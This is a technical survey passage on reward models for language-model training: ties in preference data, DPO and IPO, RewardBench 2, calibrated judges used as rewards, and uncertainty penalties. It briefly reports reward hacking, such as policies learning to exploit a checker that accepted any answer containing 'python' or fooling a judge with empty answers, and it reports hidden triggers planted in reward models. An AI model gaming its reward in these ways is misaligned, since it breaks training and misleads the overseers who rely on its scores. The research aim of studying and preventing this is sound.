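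A complementary approach is to search for bad answers that get full marks, the error in the last signal of the theorem's table. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers that satisfied the rubric but contained a serious defect, such as an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The same model, in a separate role, then revised the rubric to catch the defect. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for unrefined rubrics. When the model wrote answers that satisfied the rubric without deliberately including defects, accuracy was 72.8%, so the search for bad answers accounted for much of the gain.

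The same paper reports results for policies trained on the rubrics. With rubrics from the *Chasing the Tail* method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 12.3 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, but only 3.0 after a correction for answer length. With the repaired rubrics, it gained 11.9 points, or 4.7 after the correction. Most of the model's apparent progress therefore disappeared under the correction, even with rubrics that had survived a deliberate attack. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction barely changed the gain from either method, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

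## Forced choices between equally good answers

Rubrics often give good answers the same score, but reward models trained on comparisons can score them too far apart. This happens because many preference datasets record a winner for every pair, even when both answers are equally good. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, an annotator comparing "red" and "green" has to pick one, and the training loss treats that pick as evidence of higher quality.

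Annotators agree less on comparisons than on simpler judgments. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people labeled AI-generated videos. Their agreement was 0.35 when they compared two videos and 0.49 when they decided whether a single video passed a quality check, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

### From a near tie to near certainty

Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If many of them compare the pair, the average Bradley-Terry loss for a score gap of $\Delta$ in A's favor is

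$$-0.55\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.45\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.55$, at a gap of 0.20. If only one person compares the pair and picks A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

| Gap | Stated chance that A wins | Loss with many labels | Loss with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.688 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.763 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.399 | 0.049 |
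| 5 | 99.3% | 2.257 | 0.007 |

The last column keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that can tell its training pairs apart can lower its loss by widening every gap, however weak or strong the real preference is. With gaps of 5, it would assign 99.3% probability to every recorded winner. But if annotators split 55/45 on every pair, a second annotator would agree with the first on only $0.55^2+0.45^2=50.5\%$ of them.

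The result looks like an excellent reward signal. If a policy gives the two answers equally often, a reward gap of 5 produces a reward variance of 6.25, about 600 times the variance at the correct gap of 0.20. The model's ranking also matches the label on every training pair.

The size of this effect depends on whether the model can tell the pairs apart. If it scores them all using a few shared features, conflicting labels on similar pairs work like repeated labels on one pair, and the gap stays near 0.20. Large neural networks fall between these two cases. Stopping training early also limits the gaps.

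### DPO, IPO and the KL penalty

The same problem affects DPO. Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ideal DPO policy as

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the last factor, by which training multiplies the winner's odds against the loser.

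| Preference probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If each pair has one label and the policy can fit them all, the data look the same as if $p$ were 1 for every pair. The ideal factor is then infinite for any positive β. Raising β slows the policy down, but the KL penalty no longer limits how far it eventually moves. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's scores stay finite after finite training, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

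*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implied rewards tend toward infinity. The resulting policies often give almost no probability even to the preferred answers. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 10,000 times less likely, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to answers that no annotator has compared.

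Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar, Guo and colleagues proposed as an alternative, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ plays the same role as β. The loss is zero when the winner's log-odds have risen by $1/(2\tau)$, and it increases if they rise further. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, which corresponds to a 148-fold rise in the winner's odds. When a pair has many labels split 55/45, 55% of them set a target of +5 and 45% set a target of −5. The average loss is lowest at 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.65.

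IPO therefore makes the penalty effective again. But it can't determine how strong a preference is from one label, so a near tie that one person has judged gets the same 148-fold target as a unanimous choice.

Yang and colleagues criticize DPO on other grounds. DPO rewards improvement over the starting policy, so its loss can fall while the policy still gives the losing answer a higher probability than the winning one. If the starting policy makes the loser 20 times as likely as the winner, reducing that ratio to 10 lowers the loss. They show that DPO is equivalent to ranking with a target margin that can be negative, and they add constraints to make the effective margin non-negative.

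For near ties, though, leaving the loser ahead can be the right result. With $p=0.55$ and β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the winner's odds by only 7.4, so a loser that began 20 times as likely as the winner should still be 2.7 times as likely. Forcing the winner ahead would make the policy follow a nearly random choice.

They also argue that a policy can get stuck preferring the loser because DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves. In this example the effect is small, since the pair's weight in the gradient falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two answers are equally likely. It could matter for long answers, since the weight would fall to 0.007 if the starting log-probabilities differed by 50.

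### Near ties in DPO's training data

Chen and colleagues tested how near ties affect ordinary DPO. For each sentence in a translation dataset, the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b wrote 32 translations, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The researchers paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two different translations with the closest scores to make a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner.

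Adding the tied pairs, which then made up half the data, lowered translation quality at nearly every KL divergence and kept the policy closer to its starting point. Results were similar but weaker in a summarization test where about 15% of the pairs were near ties.

If the policy had memorized the arbitrary labels, one would expect it to have moved further from its starting point. Chen and colleagues explain the result by treating the tied pairs as having $p=0.5$, for which the ideal policy leaves the odds unchanged. Presumably the policy found no feature that reliably separated winners from losers, so the labels largely canceled out. Forced choices should do more harm when annotators break ties consistently, for example by always choosing the longer answer, because the policy can then learn the tiebreaker.

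Developers often avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers dropped pairs with similar answers, and that Qwen2's developers kept only the most and least preferred of several samples. This removes the arbitrary labels but also leaves the model with no examples of good answers that deserve similar scores.

### Name a color of the rainbow

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether reward models separate answers that should tie. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. The sixth category, Ties, has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as the rainbow question.

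The Ties score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5 and 2 points, and the incorrect answer "brown" 1. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the two correct answers are 3 points apart while "green" is only 1 point above "brown". Malik and colleagues want the reward for being correct to outweigh the reward for giving one particular correct answer, so that training doesn't needlessly reduce variety.

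Among the 21 models with the highest overall scores, Ties scores ranged from 67 to 91. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81 on Ties. A smaller model from the same family, based on Qwen3-4B, scored 97 at spotting off-topic answers but only 67 on Ties. Ties has 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. A model can also score low because it ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so the score doesn't measure overconfidence alone.

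Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and some of those results fit the account of memorized labels. At the highest learning rate they tried, one model's Ties score fell from 40 after one pass through the data to 31 after three. At the two lower rates, it rose from 46 to 50 and from 52 to 58. But the model's overall score also fell at the highest rate, from 56 to 50, so general damage to the model may explain much of the drop in its Ties score.

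### Best-of-n and PPO disagree

To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts useful behavior, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The correlation with the Ties score alone was weaker, which makes sense because most of these tasks require a correct answer, and when several answers are correct, it doesn't matter which correct one the reward model picks.

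The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to make much difference.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, that model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
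|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that matched the policy and its prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The Llama-based models were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy.

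Across all 17 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Without the three models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is about −0.72. That negative figure mostly reflects the Llama-based models and doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine matched models, score and result were almost unrelated. The benchmark can identify terrible reward models, but above a fairly low threshold it doesn't predict which will train the best policy.

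The Ties score did no better. The reward model that scored 40 on Ties produced the best policy, at 60.7, and the one that scored 31 produced a policy at 60.2. Separating equal answers therefore did no visible harm in these runs. But average scores on tasks like these would barely change if a policy lost variety, and Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

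### Preferences that change with the wording

An answer and a faithful paraphrase of it should also get nearly the same score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases where the scores differ enough to reverse a preference. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if the model ranks them correctly at first, but wrongly after a change that preserves their substance and wouldn't change people's preference. The paper tests rewording, added stock phrases and hidden triggers planted during training.

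If a good answer scores 1 point higher than a bad one, and rewording can move each score by 0.6 points, rewording both can reverse their order. A model can therefore have wide gaps between scores and still be fragile, if much of the width comes from features such as phrasing.

The paper attributes the reversals to features that predict preferences in the training data but stop predicting them when the input changes slightly. It looks for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features. Inputs that reversed a preference activated a distinct set of features, and suppressing those features substantially reduced the errors without retraining the reward model. Some of the changes came from a search for wording that would cause a reversal, so the experiments show that reversals are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

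### How well calibrated are reward models?

Overconfident gaps should show up as calibration error, which Thies and colleagues measured on RewardBench 2. They found that it was imperfectly linked to accuracy, most strongly for safety and staying on topic, and most weakly for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a model's confidence can track safety and relevance because these come in degrees, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

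Part of the link follows from the way they measured the error. Each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the test pools the model's stated probabilities for all four. Consider a reward model that is always certain, giving its favorite a probability of 1 and the others 0. If its accuracy is $a$, the favorites are a quarter of all predictions and are right a fraction $a$ of the time. The other three quarters contain the correct answer with frequency $(1-a)/3$. The expected calibration error is then

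$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac14(1-a)+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3}=\tfrac12(1-a)$$

A model with 70% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.15, and one with 90% accuracy an error of 0.05. Calibration would follow accuracy perfectly, even though neither model's confidence would indicate when it might be wrong. At the other extreme, a model that gave each of the four answers a 25% probability would have no calibration error but couldn't choose between them. Models between these extremes make the link between accuracy and calibration imperfect.

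Thies and colleagues left out the Ties category because its prompts have more than one correct answer. Their results therefore cover only confidence in right answers over wrong ones, and a model could do well on their measure while strongly preferring one correct answer, such as "red", to another, such as "green".

### Labeling ties as ties

The most direct remedy is to include tied pairs in the reward model's training data, with the loss

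$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

A tie label splits one vote equally between the two answers, so its loss is smallest when the reward gap is 0. Even one tie label keeps the best gap finite. If a pair has one forced choice and one tie label, the votes are 1.5 to 0.5, so the best predicted probability is 75% and the best gap is 1.10.

Lian and colleagues used this loss for a reward model that scores generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail, and every pass ranked above every fail. Two passes counted as a tie, but two fails did not, because one failure can be much worse than another. They then used the reward model to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with a form of GRPO, and measured the results with two other automatic scores, one for how realistic people look and one for motion quality.

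| Training of the reward model | Ranking accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video generator before training* | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Without tied pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With tied pairs | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With tied pairs and a pass/fail loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Tied pairs hardly changed ranking accuracy but doubled the gain in realism. Lian and colleagues found that the top-scoring videos in each group had smaller advantages, which they believe made the generator less likely to optimize toward a few overrated videos.

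Suppose four videos in a group of eight pass and four fail, and the fails all score 0. If three passes score 2 and one scores 6, GRPO gives the outlier an advantage of 2.32 and the other passes only 0.26. If all four passes score 3, each has an advantage of 1. The gaps among passes must shrink relative to the gap between passes and fails, because GRPO cancels any uniform rescaling. For the same reason, the benefit could disappear in a group where every video passes.

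The last row of the table shows that flattening can go too far. It adds a loss that trains the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. This reduced the average margin between passes and fails from 3.72 to 2.97 and made the trained generator worse, though ranking accuracy stayed about the same. The more likely cause is that the classification loss pushes scores toward two values and erases finer differences, an effect Lian and colleagues mention. They blame the smaller margin, but a uniformly smaller margin would cancel in GRPO.

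These results suggest less reward hacking but don't measure it directly. One of the two quality scores comes from a learned reward model, and the comparison doesn't track how quality changed as the proxy reward rose.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that creates tied pairs by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question. The answers are now equally useless, so the pair gets a tie label, and the reward model learns to ignore differences in length or style. Crome also uses a language model to improve or worsen answers in one respect at a time, which gives extra pairs with a clear winner.

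Srivastava and colleagues used reward models to choose among $n$ answers to each of 2,985 prompts, then had GPT-4 compare the choices. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28% of prompts and the standard reward model's on 14% with $n=4$, and on 45% and 22% with $n=32$. Among prompts with a winner, Crome won about two-thirds of the time at every $n$. This advantage was large but did not grow with stronger selection, although one might expect it to if Crome mainly prevented overoptimization. On a safety test, however, Crome's advantage in avoiding harmful answers did grow with $n$.

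Those comparisons combine the effects of both kinds of extra pair. When Srivastava and colleagues left out the tied pairs, the reward model did worse on RewardBench and on a test with reworded inputs, so the ties themselves helped. But Crome's tied answers are equally bad, while SoliReward's are equally good. Strong optimization concentrates on the top of the reward scale, so ties between good answers should do more to limit it.

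### Margin terms push the other way

Some developers have tried to make reward models separate answers more. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, subtract a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

The winner now needs a lead that is larger by $m$ to reach the same loss. In one experiment, GPT-4 graded how much better each winner was, from distinctly superior to negligibly better, and the grade set the margin $m$. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the full test set. These gains in ranking are small, and they don't show whether a policy trained on the scores would exploit them less.

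Graded margins are reasonable in principle because they add the information that a forced choice leaves out. A near tie can have a margin close to zero, while a clear win has a large one. But Qin and colleagues also propose a version that needs no grades. It compares each pair's gap with the average gap in its training batch and applies that average as a margin to every pair below it. Near ties should have below-average gaps, so this version widens the gap between answers whose scores should stay closest.

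The next table compares the best gap for one pair under each loss. For IPO, the gap is in the policy's implied reward, which is $\tau$ times the change in log-odds.

| Loss | One label | Many labels, split 55/45 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | unlimited | 0.20 |
| With one tie label added per choice | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| With a margin of 1 | unlimited | 0.37 |
| With a margin of 3 | unlimited | 1.55 |
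| IPO | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A fixed margin of 3 turns a 55% preference into a predicted 82%, even with unlimited data. Tie labels understate a preference that is real but weak, since adding one tie label for every choice halves the gap.

Training can use both tie labels and margins if the tied pairs are marked in the data. Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO on older statistical models that allow for ties. One uses Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which judges declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive. In that version, the probability of a win is $\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$, so the loss on clear pairs is the same as the margin loss with $m=\alpha$. Tied pairs get a separate term that pulls their gap toward zero. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3\approx1.1$, so two equally good answers tie half the time. With either version, adding tied pairs to the translation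 and summarization data did not reduce quality as it did in ordinary DPO, and the policy still stayed closer to its starting point.

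## A calibrated judge used as the reward

Reward models trained on comparisons produce scores that mean little on their own. A judge can instead give the probability that an answer is correct, which anyone with the right answers can check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used such a probability as the reward to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. The model improved as much as a copy trained with the answer key, although the judge never saw the key. But the experiment is a better test of how to extract a judgment from a language model than of calibration, because the comparison judge went through the same calibration step.

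### From a question to a reward

The judge, FxAI-DM, comes from FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work. It is a 26-billion-parameter network built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. It takes a problem, an answer and a question with named options. Here the question is whether the final answer is correct or incorrect. An extra output layer, the readout, turns the network's last internal state into a probability for each option, and the judge generates no text.

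Language models often favor an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers ask each question twice, with the options in both orders, and average the two probabilities. They then convert the average $p$ into a reward with Platt scaling, the same two-parameter fit that *WildReward* applied to score gaps:

$$r=\sigma\Big(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\Big)$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labeled answers that four other language models gave to mathematics problems, and kept both fixed during training.

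For comparison, they made an ordinary judge from the same Qwen3.8-27B. It was given the same prompt in both option orders, but its probability came from how likely the model was to write each option's letter next. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) had already used this kind of probability as a reward, though its verifier also saw a reference answer. The ordinary judge had its own Platt fit on the same 1,024 answers. The table applies the two published fits to four raw probabilities.

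| Raw probability | FxAI-DM ($a=1.036$, $b=-0.556$) | Ordinary judge ($a=0.718$, $b=-0.799$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Both fits lower most scores, but neither changes the order of any two answers, so they would not affect best-of-n. They can affect the training here because the researchers used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of each gap matters. The gap between raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 shrinks from 0.80 to 0.79 for FxAI-DM and to 0.60 for the ordinary judge.

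### Training against an answer key and a coin flip

Each run lasted 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, and the runs differed only in the reward. The random reward was a coin flip. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with four attempts at each.

| Reward | MATH500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 |
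| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 3.35 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 |

Random rewards are an important control for Qwen models. In principle they teach nothing, since a reward that ignores the answer has an expected policy gradient of zero. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

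Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes it to contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, biases training toward what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B also improved substantially after training on incorrect rewards, though with weaker signs of memorization.

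In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, FxAI-DM beat the random reward by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 6.05), so the gain did come from the reward. Contamination could still have made it larger, if an informative reward brings out memorized answers better than a random one does. The newer and harder AIME 2024 and 2025 sets could help settle this, but together they have only 60 problems, and the 3.3-point gain on them was not statistically significant.

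The match with the answer key is also approximate, because the interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to 1.50 points. Each reward had only one training run, and evaluating one checkpoint twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so much of the benefit may come from using a strong model to train a weak one.

FxAI-DM's average score never rose above the policy's true accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy didn't exploit it. But the test lasted only 100 steps. Other policies that Gupta and Joshi describe took about 170 steps to settle on empty answers that fooled a judge, 250 to exploit a logic checker, and 450 to diverge from the true reward under a fine-tuned verifier.

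### Better ranking or better calibration?

The ordinary judge is the most informative control, and its policy scored only 1.30 points below FxAI-DM's (interval −0.50 to 3.10). Halfway through training, the ordinary judge's policy was ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

As measuring instruments, the judges differed more clearly. The next table compares them on the 25,600 answers that each one scored during training.

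| On the policy's own answers | FxAI-DM | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |

FxAI-DM was better at both calibration and ranking, so its small lead in training could come from either. Much of the difference in calibration shouldn't affect GRPO. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average score and accuracy, and that gap accounts for most of the error in both columns. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too low, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's mean. But the ordinary judge mainly undervalued correct answers, which brought their scores closer to those of wrong answers and made the signal less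 sharp.

A comparison on fixed data separates ranking from calibration better. On PPE, the benchmark that supplied the calibration answers, the researchers gave both judges the same 100 labels and tested them on other questions. Their calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.058 and 0.059. But FxAI-DM scored a correct answer above a wrong one 80.9% of the time, against 70.9% for the ordinary judge, and had a lower Brier score (0.184 against 0.222). Because the two were about equally calibrated, the lower Brier score must come almost entirely from FxAI-DM being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

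Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also improved a judge by changing its readout. They left Qwen3-1.7B unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal state to predict whether GPT-4o would say that an answer met a criterion. On science questions, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) was 0.835, compared with 0.443 for the same model's written verdicts. Using the classifier's probabilities as the reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge that took over ten times as long. The two judges differ in readout, size and whether they give probabilities or yes-or-no verdicts, so this comparison doesn't isolate calibration either.

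A direct test would train one policy on FxAI-DM's raw probabilities and another on the calibrated ones, which rank the answers in the same order. Neither team ran this test. The small change in FxAI-DM's gaps suggests that the two policies would be similar.

The judges' ranking advantage could also help only to a limited extent, because in 57% of the training groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, and neither judge gave much useful signal in those groups.

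### Where an exact checker gives no signal

A program that compares final answers with an answer key gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the program makes no mistakes, this reward is perfectly calibrated and as sharp as the true reward. Real checkers make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. Code checkers usually make the opposite error, since unit tests often pass faulty programs.

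If a checker accepts a fraction $\rho_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho_-$ of correct ones, at random, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\rho_++(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, so the errors multiply the learning signal by $J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a $J$ of 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a $J$ of 0.50.

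Random errors do little harm. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped ($J=0.2$), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far worse. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on an arithmetic task fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

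An exact checker's other weakness is that it gives no gradient when every attempt fails. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems and succeeded at most three times in eight on 1,758. Agnihotri and Kapoor used those 1,758 problems to test whether a judge could do better than an exact checker.

They asked FxAI-DM a second question, which step of a solution contains the first error. If $q_k$ is its probability for step $k$ of $n$, and $q_0$ is its probability that there is no error, then

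$$\text{progress}=q_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

A five-step solution that certainly goes wrong at step 4 has a progress score of 0.6. Half of the progress score counts as partial credit, so a failed attempt can earn up to 0.5.

In a test of whether the judge was finding real errors, the original model restarted 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the flagged step. It recovered 13.3% of the time when restarted before that step and 6.9% when restarted after it. For a randomly chosen step, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%.

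They then trained three policies on the hard problems, for 50 steps each.

| Reward on hard problems | MATH500 | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| FxAI-DM's probability and partial credit | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key and FxAI-DM's partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The policy trained without the answer key improved, but scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained with it. That gap isn't statistically significant, but the policy trained without the key was also less accurate on the training problems (19.6% against 23.0%). Partial credit could lead a policy to produce half-right answers instead of correct ones, but it did no visible harm when the answer key decided which answers were correct. Its benefit over the answer key alone is too small to be sure of.

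### Why the judge overestimated hard answers

On the hard problems, FxAI-DM gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The Platt fit is a likely cause. In the answers used for the fit, 36% were correct. If the hard set differed only in having fewer correct answers, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds for every answer by

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}\approx0.36$$

A score of 0.5 should then have been 0.27. For the same reason, FxAI-DM's scores were slightly too low on the full training set, where correct answers were more common than in the calibration data.

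Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the weaker training result and propose recalibrating with about 100 labels from hard problems. That would make the probabilities more accurate but might not help the policy much. The correction above would turn scores of 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.77 and 0.08, keeping their order and narrowing the gap only from 0.70 to 0.68.

Poorer discrimination is probably the more serious problem. On these problems, FxAI-DM scored a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time, down from 95.6% on the full set, and gave only 65% of correct answers a probability above 0.5. With partial credit included, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. Some of that 0.41 was intended, since failed solutions averaged about 0.5 in progress and would have earned roughly 0.25 even from a judge certain they were wrong.

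*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Calibrating them largely removed the bias. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

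FxAI-DM's calibration also transferred unevenly to other subjects. With the calibration fitted on mathematics, its calibration error was 0.074 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but 0.142 on code. Programs to which it gave a raw probability above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. A judge that reads code without running it will miss some failures, and rescaling its probabilities cannot show which programs have them.

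### Coding agents and the same open question

The best independent evidence that a reward model can do well at best-of-n selection and still be a poor training signal comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which describes reward models for agents that fix software bugs. Two early models were about equally good at picking the best of many attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The one that produced steady progress had a third of the other's calibration error, but it was also much better at separating successful attempts from failed ones (by 0.095 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

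The final model, SWE-RM, worked best when combined with unit tests. The combined reward added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a bonus of 1 for passing the tests, so attempts with the same test result could still get different rewards. The trained agent solved 54.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with the tests alone. On four other benchmarks, a poorly calibrated reward model produced much worse agents than SWE-RM. On SWE-bench Live, for example, the agent trained with the poorly calibrated model solved 12.0% of tasks, while the agent trained with SWE-RM as the only reward solved 20.4%. But the poorly calibrated model had learned from 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000, and was also worse at ranking.

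A calibrated score does not necessarily give the same expected policy gradient as the true outcome, although Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that it does. For example, a judge that gives every attempt the same average score is calibrated but provides no gradient. Their argument fails because attempts with the same score don't all push the policy in the same direction.

The paper's experiments on training data produced two reward models that could be compared to isolate the effect of calibration. The model trained on equal numbers of successful and failed examples had a calibration error of 0.132, and the one trained on eight failures per success had an error of 0.349, but the two ranked attempts almost equally well (0.782 and 0.778). The paper reports no policies trained on either model.

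### Rewards with an allowance for doubt

A calibrated probability is a single number, but some reward models output a distribution of possible rewards, so that training can penalize answers whose rewards are uncertain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach, in which the difference between two answers' scores follows a standard logistic distribution.

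Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty by imagining an adversary that shifts the distribution toward low rewards but pays a KL cost for doing so. The reward to optimize is then

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward distribution for that answer. The approximation is exact for a normal distribution. With β = 0.1, an answer with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 is worth 0.45, while one with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is worth 0.65. Unlike Platt scaling, the penalty can therefore reverse the order of two answers.

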